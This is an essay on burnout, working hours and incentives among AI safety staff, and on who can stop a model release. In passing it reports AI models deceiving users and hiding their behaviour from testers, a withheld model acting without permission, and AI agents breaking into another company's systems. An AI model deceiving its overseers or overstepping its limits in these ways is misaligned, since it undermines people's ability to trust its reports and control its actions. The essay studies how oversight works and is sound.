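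Organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, according to a 2025 estimate that is probably an undercount. People who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026. Yearly places aren't directly comparable with jobs, and many fellowships last only three months, but the field trains too many people for its size to offer most of them a permanent post soon. Among 647 alumni of nine fellowships, more than a fifth had done at least one other. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and more recently between 4% and 7%. When it followed up 18 fellows five months after their fellowship extensions ended, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed.

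Eighteen people are too few to generalise from, and some fellowships pay well. But a postdoc's contract usually lasts a year or more, while Sam has to apply for his next position within months of starting his current one.

The ordinary explanation also fits some of Greenberg's other results. Only 22% of respondents chose fear of death as one of their difficulties and 29% chose depression or hopelessness, far fewer than had trouble switching off. Greenberg thought that people sometimes compete over who can "grind themselves the hardest", and Rodriguez admitted that she wanted to work longer partly to be admired for it. Capabilities staff who don't mention extinction describe similar exhaustion. But guilt came up almost as often as burnout, which is harder to explain by short contracts.

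The two causes probably make each other worse. Sam's insecurity keeps him at his desk, and his belief that the work could save lives stops him from resenting it. A better survey could help separate them by comparing people who have the same job and type of contract but disagree about the risk from AI. In the meantime, the ordinary causes deserve more attention from employers, because a manager can extend a contract or move a deadline but can't quickly remove the danger of AI.

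### Hours at the companies

Nobody publishes reliable figures for hours worked at frontier AI companies. Most of what we know comes from BBC interviews from August 2026 and scattered accounts by former employees. The table separates what companies or their leaders have said about hours from what staff say they worked.

| Company | What the company or its leaders said or required | What staff reported |
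|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Urged other employers to try a 32-hour week at full pay | At least 70 hours in most weeks (one former technical employee); more than 90 in some weeks before launches |
| Anthropic | No weekly figure | More than 90 hours in some weeks before launches |
| Google | A 2025 memo to staff working on Gemini called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" | Frequent all-night work when internal systems failed (one former engineer) |
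| Meta | Moved staff to urgent AI teams without a choice | Late nights, weekends and a feeling of being on call; no weekly figure |

Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, sent the Google memo to people building the company's Gemini models. It is clear evidence of what a powerful person wanted, but not of how many people complied. OpenAI's reported practice conflicts with its public message. According to 聯合新聞網's *能減少工時…AI有望帶來週休3日*, a Taiwanese summary, the former technical employee told the BBC that the company never tried the four-day week while he was there, and described frequent crisis meetings and harsh performance reviews that could end in sudden dismissal. Such reviews can set an expectation about hours even if nobody states a number.

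*Wired* reported in summer 2025 that many OpenAI staff had been working 80 hours a week, and that the company was largely closing for a week to let them recover. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left OpenAI, wrote the same year about the seven weeks in which a small team built the coding tool Codex. He came back early from paternity leave for it, worked until eleven or midnight most nights and got up with his baby at 5:30. He called it the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade and wrote about it with obvious pride.

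AI start-ups may be as demanding. Orosz (2025) reported in *The Pulse #142* that weeks of 80 hours or more were becoming normal there. The OpenAI employee who spoke to the BBC moved to a start-up and now works 50 to 60 hours a week outside launch periods, which he considers an improvement. In July 2026, Lilian Weng, who previously led safety work at OpenAI, gave up her position at Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded. She told colleagues she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life and could not keep up the pace, according to IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026).

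These accounts come disproportionately from people with a grievance or an impressive story, who are more likely to talk to a journalist. Time-diary research has also found that people who report very long weeks tend to overestimate their hours, often by a lot. A 90-hour week leaves 78 hours for sleep and everything else, which is possible for a few weeks, but some people who remember working 90 hours may have worked 75. Almost none of the evidence is about safety staff specifically, but a tester whose work has to fit between the end of training and the launch date presumably works long hours at the same times as everyone else.

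The law doesn't prevent long hours in California. The United States sets no general limit on adults' working hours, while European Union rules cap the average week at 48 hours including overtime, as Realtid's *AI skulle ge mer fritid* points out. Britain kept the 48-hour rule after leaving the EU but lets individual workers opt out.

AI tools could in principle shorten the working week, but they may instead lead people to take on more work. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed a technology company with about 200 employees for eight months and conducted 40 long interviews. Staff who used AI finished tasks faster, then took on a wider range of work and let more of it spill into their own time, according to *Сотрудники OpenAI и других техногигантов рассказали о неделях до 90 часов* (2026). The study covered only one company, which was not a frontier AI company, but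 if Ruth gets a program that reads half her transcripts, her manager may respond by doubling the number of tests.

### What the extra hours produce

During the First World War, British officials recorded the hours and output of munitions workers, most of them women, who made parts for shells. The economist John Pencavel reanalysed the records a century later. Up to about 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour produced less than the one before, and a 70-hour week produced hardly more than a 56-hour week. Workers also produced less when they worked on Sundays than when they spread the same number of hours over six days.

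By these numbers, a worker who went from 49 hours to 70 gained at most about 14% in output for 43% more time, because 56 hours is 14% more than 49 and output above 49 hours grew more slowly than hours did.

The study doesn't apply directly to AI research, though many people who quote it treat it as if it did. The munitions workers did repetitive physical work and produced things that an inspector could count. Ruth's transcript reading is a little like that, but Karl's work is different, as is Sam's when he designs a new test, because a single good idea may be worth more than a month of routine work. Researchers sometimes have such ideas on a walk, which makes counting hours less meaningful, and sometimes at the end of a long day of absorbed work, which supports letting them carry on. The study is still a good reason to expect diminishing returns, though it gives very little reason to think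 that they start at 49 hours for everyone. Nobody seems to have measured how AI researchers' output changes with their hours in a comparable way.

Managers in knowledge work may not notice when longer hours bring diminishing returns. The sociologist Erin Reid studied a large consulting firm that expected total availability. Some of the men worked much less than their colleagues, let people assume otherwise, and received performance reviews as good as those of men who did work all the time. The study covered only one firm, but it suggests that a reputation for working 80-hour weeks can affect reviews more than the hours actually worked.

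Junior doctors are a closer comparison than munitions workers, because their mistakes matter and they have to notice small signs in a lot of information. In a 2004 trial at a Boston hospital, new doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious medical errors when they worked a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or longer, than when they worked shorter shifts and fewer hours a week.

Later trials look less favourable to shorter shifts. One trial randomly assigned 117 American surgical training programmes either to keep to strict limits on shift length or to lengthen shifts when they saw fit. About 9% of patients in each group died or had serious complications. A similar trial in 63 internal medicine programmes found no meaningful difference in deaths. These results would not support a company's claim that long hours are harmless, because both groups in each trial had the same limit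 of 80 hours a week on average. The trials compared two ways of arranging a very long week, and did not test whether 50 hours would have been safer. Hospitals also have senior doctors and nurses who catch a junior doctor's mistakes, whereas perhaps nobody will reread a transcript that Ruth has passed.

In the trial most relevant to Ruth, published in 2020 and run in six children's intensive care units, doctors on a schedule without very long shifts made about 50% more serious errors than doctors who worked them. The hospitals had shortened the shifts without always hiring enough people, so each doctor looked after nearly nine patients on average instead of fewer than seven. After the researchers adjusted for the number of patients, the shorter schedule was no longer associated with more errors. If Ruth's manager sends her home at six but leaves her with the same 200 transcripts and the same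 Monday launch, she may do worse than if she had stayed. To protect her and the public, he also has to reduce her workload.

Long hours can also harm health over the years. The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated in 2021 that working 55 or more hours a week caused about 745,000 deaths from stroke and heart disease in 2016. People who worked those hours had an estimated 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of dying from heart disease than people who worked 35 to 40 hours. These estimates come from observational studies, and people who work long hours may differ in other ways, such as smoking more. Most of those who died were aged 60 to 79 and had worked such hours in middle age or later.

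A tester in her thirties has a very small risk of stroke, and it would still be very small after a 35% increase. One year of long hours adds little to it. The estimates are therefore a much stronger objection to asking her for a career of long weeks than for a month of them. They probably apply about as well to researchers as to other office workers, since the likely mechanisms are stress, poor sleep and sitting still.

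### Sprinting because little time is left

Some people in AI safety accept all of this but think it doesn't matter. They argue that if AI becomes extremely dangerous within two years, what they could have achieved in year ten is irrelevant, so it makes no sense to save their strength for it.

Greenberg, who has studied many self-help techniques, rejects this way of thinking about work. He compares it to trying to win a race by running at full speed the whole way, and points out that even an athlete who cares only about winning takes rest days. His opinion is sensible, but it doesn't answer someone who believes the work will only have to be sustained for a short time.

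Suppose Ruth goes from 49 hours a week to 70 and gets the full 14% more done. Over a year, she gains about seven ordinary weeks of work, but if the schedule makes her ill for six months of that year, she loses about 30. Sprinting therefore increases her expected output for the year as long as it raises the chance of such an illness by less than about 25 percentage points. That threshold is surprisingly high, and the case for sprinting through a single decisive year is stronger than its critics usually allow.

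Now suppose that AI stays dangerous for five years, and that exhaustion drives her out of the field permanently after the first. Her colleagues lose four years of her work, or about 208 weeks, in return for the seven gained by sprinting. Sprinting is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of leaving this way by less than about 3.5 percentage points. The decision therefore depends heavily on how sure she is about when the crucial year will come. Someone who began sprinting in 2023 because she expected it to be 2025 would be finishing her fourth year of sprinting by now. Even someone who thinks the crucial year is most likely two years away should keep some energy in reserve in case it is six years away.

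The calculation is also only right if she makes no more mistakes in hour 70 than in hour 20. In a laboratory experiment published in 2003, 48 healthy adults spent two weeks on different amounts of sleep. Those who had six hours a night or less got steadily worse at tests of attention and memory, until they performed like people who had gone one or two nights without sleep. They barely noticed the decline. Their ratings of their own sleepiness levelled off after a few days while their performance kept falling.

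This applies fairly well to safety testing, since Ruth has to stay alert for rare events in a long stream of dull text. In the first batch, 11 of 200 runs contained the failure. Suppose, using invented rates, that she misses one failure in 20 when rested and one in five when exhausted. In a batch with 11 failures, she would miss about half a failure on average when rested and about two when exhausted. If a model hides its behaviour only once in 200 runs, her chance of missing it rises from 5% to 20%. The real rates may differ, but there is little doubt that she would miss more when exhausted. Ruth is badly placed to judge when she is that tired, so a colleague who has slept should decide whether she goes on.

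An exhausted tester's report looks just like a good one, so the effects of exhaustion are harder to notice in testing than in capabilities engineering, where they usually show up as less code or worse code that someone has to fix.

A short burst of work still makes sense in some cases, such as Ruth's first weekend, because the work has to affect a decision on Monday, she already knows the test, and she can rest afterwards. Suppose instead that she sprints for four weeks, getting a quarter more done each week than usual, and then needs two weeks at half speed to recover. She gains one week's work and loses one, so the sprint is worthwhile only if work done before the deadline is more valuable than work done after it. That is often true of a safety test before a release, but almost never of a research paper without a deadline.

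Sprinting becomes a problem when the company has eight releases a year. With three weeks of sprinting before each and one week of recovery after, Ruth spends 32 weeks a year sprinting or recovering. That leaves 20 for everything else, including building the automatic log checker that would shorten the sprints. If she postpones it whenever a release is near, each emergency makes the next one more likely. Her managers also learn that the tests can be done in three weeks, and set the next launch date accordingly. After a year or so, the sprint becomes the normal schedule, and they will have to ask for even more when a real emergency comes.

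The people in the survey have experienced this pattern. One described alternating between frantic, anxious work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". Greenberg called such cycles an ineffective strategy even for someone who cares only about doing good.

A manager who asks for a sprint should therefore be able to say which decision the work will affect, what date the sprint will end, and when Ruth will get the time back. If the manager says she'll get it back "after the next release", Ruth has good reason to treat the request as a permanent change in her hours and to ask for a second tester instead. If the next two years really are decisive, as people with short timelines believe, the company has even more reason to hire someone now.

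### What helps

The evidence on support is uneven, and much of what safety organisations offer rests on the weaker part of it.

The strongest evidence is for treating people who are already ill. Many randomised trials support cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety and depression, and behavioural activation, in which a depressed person gradually returns to activities she used to enjoy. These results should hold for researchers too. But most of Greenberg's respondents were strained but not clinically ill, and a treatment for depression may do less for someone whose main problem is working on weekends.

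Moderate evidence suggests that changing the job reduces burnout more than training the worker does. A 2017 review pooled 19 controlled studies of programmes for doctors. The benefits were small overall, but larger when the hospital changed schedules, workloads or ways of working than when it taught doctors to cope. Doctors resemble safety testers in responsibility and pressure, so this is probably the best guide we have for an AI company. Similarly, in a British survey of more than 46,000 workers, those who took part in individual wellbeing programmes, such as resilience training or apps, were on the whole no better off than colleagues who didn't. But the survey covered only one point in time, and unhappy people may be more likely to sign up.

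Evidence for shorter weeks is promising but not conclusive. In trials at 141 organisations in six countries, nearly 2,900 employees moved to a four-day week without losing pay. After six months, they reported less burnout and better health than staff at a small group of comparison companies. The organisations had volunteered, and none was competing to release a frontier model. OpenAI urged others to run such trials, and one at OpenAI itself would have helped show whether the results apply to frontier labs.

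Research on switching off from work is mostly surveys. People who stop thinking about work in the evening tend to be less exhausted, but an easier job could explain both. The evidence for Greenberg's practical suggestions is about as strong. He advises people to follow a few trusted sources of AI news and ignore the others, and to rest in ways they are glad of afterwards, such as taking a walk or calling a friend. He also points out that Ruth does not need to convince a sceptical relative that AI is dangerous before telling him that her job is wearing her down.

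The weakest evidence is what people in the field say worked for them. Those who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family were especially likely to name these as the most helpful things they had done. Many advised newcomers to keep friends outside the field and to act on early signs such as poor sleep, before they collapse. One provider of group therapy for effective altruists estimates that its programme can give participants four to eight more productive hours a week. That would be a remarkable gain, but the estimate isn't independent. This advice is inexpensive to follow and unlikely to do harm, so a person can reasonably try it without waiting for a trial, though it doesn't justify an employer's treating it as a substitute for a second tester.

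Some of the people under most strain have no employer to ask for help. A company's health plan doesn't cover Inés, who works through an agency, or Sam, who is on a fellowship. The fellowship may pay for counselling while it lasts, but Sam is likely to need it most in the months after it ends, when he is applying for the next one.

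## How do a firm's structure and incentives change what its staff can be asked to bear?

Ruth, unlike Sam, has an employer, and much of what wears her down comes from its decisions. The company set the release dates, decided how many testers to hire, and gave the final say over launches to someone who never reads a transcript. Another company could build an equally dangerous model and ask far less of its tester. So whether Ruth's company can fairly ask her to work another weekend depends partly on why it needs her to.

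### How a company comes to rely on volunteers

Ali and colleagues, who interviewed Dave, give a detailed account of how this happens. In 2022 they watched about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. They also approached more than 150 people, 25 of whom agreed to interviews, which lasted 30 to 70 minutes. The interviewees' employers had from about 6,000 to several hundred thousand staff. Four interviewees worked in machine learning without specific responsibility for ethics, so the study also shows how colleagues see ethics staff. The researchers found some interviewees through earlier ones, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, which could make the pattern look more widespread than it is.

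After public criticism, a company publishes ethical principles and hires people to apply them. Few employees object, and engineers tell the new staff they are happy to help. But sociologists have long noticed that an organisation's official policy can differ from what its members do, a gap they call decoupling. For example, a head teacher can announce a reform without ever visiting classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

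The company gives its ethics staff no authority over launches. They can advise, but product managers control the time and the budget. Morgan, a former ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would speak up for a team that was getting in the way of a launch. Siva, a director at a large company, had never felt the need to consult its fairness team and said that fairness problems rarely surfaced. Academics, however, had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew about responsible AI teams. Only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team at their own company.

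The company rewards people for shipping. Executives set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and staff advance by meeting those dates and raising figures such as revenue or monthly users. Preventing a harm raises none of these figures. James, an intern, had to look for proof that leaving the product alone would lose his company more money than slowing it down, and he never saw anyone find any. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising, which is a serious problem for people whose only influence comes from knowing the right colleagues.

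This leaves ethics staff to rely on persuasion. Kate, who had worked at several companies, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. Dave found out who had the most influence on a team before he presented his results. These methods sometimes worked, depending on who was in the room. When they failed, anyone who still thought a launch was wrong had to object at their own risk. One interviewee called this dangerous because slowing things down "was not built into the process".

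This can happen even if the executive who chose Monday for the launch believes in all of the company's safety principles. If Ruth were braver, she might stop one bad release, but she or her successor would face the same choice a month later. Giving her authority over the launch, or rewarding the launch team for finishing tests, would change more.

### Evidence from 161 studies

Most of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked on fairness and similar problems at large technology companies several years ago. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, reviewing 161 empirical studies of people doing this kind of work.

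Companies have made real progress. In studies from before 2022, developers often discovered a bias by chance or tested for one only after a public scandal. Since 2023, more studies have described routine tests, specialised jobs and review committees. Some companies now count good documentation towards a person's performance targets, which shows that companies can reward careful work as well as launches.

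More than 120 of the studies in the review reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Teams were badly understaffed, and people had to work beyond their formal roles to keep up, a major driver of burnout according to the review. Leaders often pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners said colleagues avoided the field for these reasons and chose projects with more resources, which presumably left even more work for those who stayed. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies.

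Deng and colleagues cite six studies linking understaffing to burnout, which mostly report what practitioners said about their own jobs. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, while only three observed people at work in a structured way and two ran controlled experiments. The evidence is therefore mostly people saying that understaffing exhausts them, with very little measurement of whether hiring more people helps. Still, different research teams heard the same complaint over six years, and it fits the finding that changing a doctor's job reduces burnout more than teaching the doctor to cope.

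The review stops at August 2025, so it misses the changes frontier AI companies made after the accidents of 2026. Most of the studies it covers also concern fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions. A company may take a tester more seriously when the danger is its own model breaking out of the company's computers. But Ruth's result could delay a much more valuable product.

### Shares and promotion

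Shares give everybody at a company a stake in its launches. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 when trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the bulk of their shares, and the co-founders up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI has not listed, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported in September that it had ruled out doing so in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since said he thinks the company will be ready to list in 2027 (Perez, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*, 2026).

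A stock market listing makes the financial effect of a delay visible to staff. Suppose an employee holds $40 million in shares. If news of a delay lowered the share price by 5%, that employee would lose $2 million on paper. Nobody knows whether a single delay would move the price that much, and investors might even welcome one after a bad accident. But a tester who recommends a delay would know roughly how much money their colleagues could lose.

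Employee shares encourage safety less than some people think, even though shareholders lose money in a disaster. Suppose an employee owns $40 million in shares and would lose $2 million if a launch were delayed. If the launch has one chance in a thousand of making the company worthless, it costs the employee an expected $40,000. An employee who cared only about the money would favour the launch until that chance reached 5%. Most of the people whom a dangerous model could hurt also own no shares in the company.

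The company's bills add to the pressure. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease computing power and other things at about $895 billion, with almost $70 billion due within a year. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Those figures give executives a strong reason to want the next model out on time. But Anthropic also held nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, which raised another $81 billion. With those reserves, a month's delay would be far easier on the company than a year without weekends would be on a tester.

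Ruth's company could change some of these incentives cheaply. It could pay testers more in cash and less in shares, and let them keep unvested shares if it dismisses them after they report an unwelcome result. It could also withhold part of an executive's bonus when it releases a model before tests are finished. People would still care about the company's success, but the person who reports bad news would no longer stand to lose the most from reporting it.

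### Rivals

Managers can truthfully say they are not free to set any date they like, because another company may release first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) argues that customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make safe products, but that competition to be first may still lead AI companies to invest too little in safety.

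An example with invented numbers shows why. Two companies are about to release similar models. Another month of testing would cost each company $100 million in delayed sales and save it $300 million on average in accidents and lawsuits, so each would be $200 million better off if both waited than if both released at once. But if only one waits, customers worth $500 million switch to the other. Compared with both releasing at once, a company whose rival waits gains $500 million by releasing and only $200 million by waiting. If its rival releases at once, it loses $300 million by waiting. So neither company waits, and each misses out on the $200 million.

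The result depends on the numbers. If customers worth only $100 million switched, each company would do better by waiting, whatever the other did. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely: the companies trust each other, they gain a lot if both cooperate, a company that cooperates alone loses little, a company that takes advantage of its rival gains little, and both suffer if neither cooperates. An industry can work on most of these, for instance by letting outsiders check what each company does.

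Some evidence suggests that rivalry directly affects safety rules. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI said in April 2025 it might "adjust" its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets Anthropic's listing documents to mean that the company will not slow the frontier of AI development on its own. Both companies seem to want relief from this competitive pressure. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint safety standards body for early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI has also offered, in a policy statement, to promote international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop.

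Competition explains why Ruth's manager wants her in on Saturday. If she works through the weekend, the company gets its test without the delay and doesn't have to choose between safety and keeping up with its rivals, but she loses her weekend. That is a poor reason to make her do it, because a costly delay is also a strong reason to pay someone else to help her. If a month's delay costs $100 million, the company could hire ten more testers at $1 million a year each and still save most of the money.

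### Who can stop a release?

Some AI developers have chosen unusual legal forms partly to resist these pressures. The table shows who in each setting can withhold a model from release, and what actions an employee with a serious concern can trigger.

| Setting | Who can stop a release | What a worried employee can set off |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Executives and the board | An internal complaint, or a lawsuit if she owns enough shares |
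| Anthropic, with its Long-Term Benefit Trust | Executives and the board; the trust only by changing directors | A report to managers or directors, but no vote on the release |
| OpenAI, under its foundation | Executives, the board and the foundation's safety committee | A pause in training, if her job is to handle alerts; otherwise an internal complaint |
| Google DeepMind, a division of Alphabet | Its own leaders and those of the parent company | An internal review |
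| Nonprofit evaluator | Nobody on its staff | A critical finding in a published report |
| Government institute | Nobody on its staff, unless the law gives it that power | A warning to the company or to ministers |

A public benefit corporation is a business that has to balance its shareholders' interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic is one under Delaware law. OpenAI's main business is one too. If such a company is listed, Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of stock sue if they think the directors have failed to balance these interests. Many Anthropic employees probably own that much, though unvested shares like Ruth's wouldn't count. But courts give directors wide latitude, and a lawsuit takes far too long to stop a launch on Monday.

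The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, who elect a majority of its directors. The trust can't itself dismiss the chief executive, NDTV Profit notes. Three directors owe their seats to the trust alone, so its majority depends on a seventh director, who may cast the deciding vote. The trust nominates this director, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the appointment needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. thezvi reads the documents as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, staff's only formal power over the trust is to help weaken it. A tester with a bad result would do better to approach the board's safety and risk committee, though she would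 have to persuade its members in time. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the committee had two members when the company filed to list.

Since 2024, OpenAI's safety committee has had the authority, with the full board, to delay a release, as Peters reported for The Verge that year. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business. In August 2026, OpenAI also gave some ordinary employees a power much closer to what Ruth needs. When its monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). They don't have to prove that the model is dangerous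 or get a vice-president's support. The rule covers training, testing and some internal use, but it doesn't let an employee block a release.

Google DeepMind's staff work for a much larger business. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind has internal bodies that review dangerous capabilities, but the parent company can overrule its leaders. A parent with huge advertising profits could bear a late model more easily than a company that sells little besides its models. But it could also decide that the model matters to all its products and can't be late.

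Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have no say in whether a company releases a model, and neither does the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models with the companies' consent. A worried employee at one of these organizations can make sure the report matches the test results. If the developer releases the model anyway, she has done her job, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for a decision her employer had no power to make.

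### Does the legal form make a difference?

Sceptics doubt that these structures will matter much when a safe decision becomes expensive. Head Topics reports that Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test of a public benefit corporation would come when the public benefit was costly, and that the law professor Stavros Gadinis thought the trust could hold Anthropic accountable for safety only up to a point. OpenAI's history supports their doubts. In November 2023, the nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff, many of whom had been about to sell shares, threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three years later, with the foundation still in charge, California sued OpenAI over what it called a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability"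 (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). No court has yet ruled on that claim.

Defenders reply that the legal form gives careful directors room to act. Anthropic has warned investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over safety and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The founders have also pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, which reduces what they can gain personally, but they may still want as much as possible to give away.

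Better evidence for the defenders is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release in autumn 2026 after its researchers raised concerns in testing. Much like the model in Ruth's test, it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems described the problems openly. But the previous version was less than a month old, and Altman said the new one would not have been good for users, so thezvi described it as a version the industry could skip without much loss. An ordinary company might have withheld the model too. The case shows that testers' findings can stop a release at OpenAI, but not whether they would if stopping it threatened the company's future.

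The sceptics seem right that a legal form won't protect Ruth by itself, but it can remove one of her employer's excuses for cutting into her sleep when time is short. The managers of a public benefit corporation can't claim that the law forces them to put shareholders first. Managers of ordinary companies don't have much of an excuse either, because courts rarely punish directors for an honest decision to delay a product.

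### Should responsibility follow control?

Dave's complaint suggests that the more a person can change an outcome, the more responsibility she should carry for it. This is fair, and it usually makes safety cheaper. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the lawyer Guido Calabresi argued for putting the cost of an accident on whoever could most cheaply have avoided it. Inside a company, that is usually someone with authority.

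Suppose three people know on Friday that 80 hours of testing remain before Monday's launch. An executive can postpone the launch by two weeks with one email. Leila, who leads the safety team, can't move the date, but she can move testers from other projects and decide what the safety report says. Ben, an engineer in his first year, maintains the code that records the model's commands. He could help by working all weekend, but he would finish less than half of the remaining tests.

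By this principle, the executive has to act first and should answer for the result if the company releases an untested model. Given her powers and pay, it is reasonable to ask her to accept a delay even if it costs her a bonus. Leila has to tell the executive in writing what her team can't finish, and refuse to describe the tests as complete. She shouldn't hide the shortage by asking her team to work until Monday morning, which would leave the executive thinking the schedule was realistic. Ben has to work carefully on his own code and promptly report any fault he finds. He may offer to help on Saturday, but the company shouldn't treat the launch as his responsibility.

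The principle needs some revision. If people were responsible only for what they currently control, the executive could avoid responsibility by making Leila "accountable for safety" without giving her a budget or a say over the date. So the executive must also be responsible for what she gave up control of, or could easily have controlled.

Control can also shift quickly. If Ben is the only person who notices on Saturday that the log has stopped working, he briefly has more power over the outcome than anyone else in the company, because nobody else can act until he tells them. He then has a strong duty to make sure somebody senior knows, even if he has to phone several people, but once they know, the decision is theirs again.

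A person may also have control but risk too much by using it. Leila can refuse to approve the report, but if she expects to lose her job for refusing, she has much less control in practice than on the organisation chart. The executive can promise that nobody will suffer for an honest report, and is therefore partly responsible for whether Leila uses her authority. None of this permits anyone to lie. Even Ben, who has hardly any control over the launch, must not alter the log to make the model look safe.

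### Gates, staffing and outside review

A company can put the principle into practice with release gates, which a model can't pass until someone with authority has accepted the evidence that it is safe enough. Without a gate, the model is released on Monday unless Ruth stops it, so if she catches flu on Saturday, it goes out untested. With a gate, the company can't release the model until somebody shows that the tests are finished, so if she is ill it has to wait or find another tester. Ruth also no longer has to win an argument against several hundred colleagues to get the time she needs.

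A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees already worked with something like this. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project, and a committee had to approve any product assessed as sensitive. Most of these interviewees liked the process. One interviewee, Gabriel, thought that raising problems early would remove most of the anger that product teams felt when problems were raised just before a launch.

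OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a more elaborate version. OpenAI divides a model's life into research in closed-off computer environments, use by its own staff, and public release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and reviewers ask whether the combined protections are strong enough for what the model can do and access. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and the foundation's safety committee may oversee it. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. For someone in Ruth's job, the earlier reviews may matter most, because a tester who finds a problem during research doesn't yet have to argue for delaying a launch.

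An understaffed release gate could make life worse for the person who signs off, since the whole company would be waiting for her signature. Suppose testing before a release takes 120 hours if nothing odd turns up and 200 hours if something does, which happens about half the time. Three testers with 40 hours each can finish only if they find nothing odd, so they will have to work weekends whenever they do. Five testers can finish either way. In quiet weeks, the extra two can build the automatic log checker that nobody has had time for.

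Frontier companies can afford testers. According to thezvi, Anthropic had about $35 billion in revenue over the year to September 2026, so a tester who cost $1 million a year would take about 0.003% of its revenue. Good testers are harder to find than to pay, but a company that can't hire enough of them can still push back its deadline.

Outside reviewers relieve Ruth in another way, because their careers don't depend on her company's approval. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will assess its models from inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will send six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

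The arrangement is less useful to an employee who wants to raise a problem discreetly. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

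It is too early to say how well any of this works. OpenAI wrote the November account itself, four months after its agents broke into another company's systems. It calls safety cases, the structured arguments that should eventually support its training decisions, an "aspirational north star". In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Many practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed feared that their procedures would turn into box-ticking, and the same could easily happen to a gate if the people who run it report to the people who want the launch.

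We also don't know whether gates reduce the burden on testers. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers, but there seems to be no public figure for extra staff or for the hours they work before a release. If the company has added reviews without adding staff to do them, its models may be safer while its testers work even longer hours.

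## How much personal risk should an employee take to raise a safety concern?

A safety review before release can fail even when it is well staffed. Ruth may finish her tests and report that the model hides what it does, and the executive in charge may release it anyway. She could still warn people outside the company, but that would break her confidentiality agreement. She could lose her job and her unvested shares, and the company could sue her and win.

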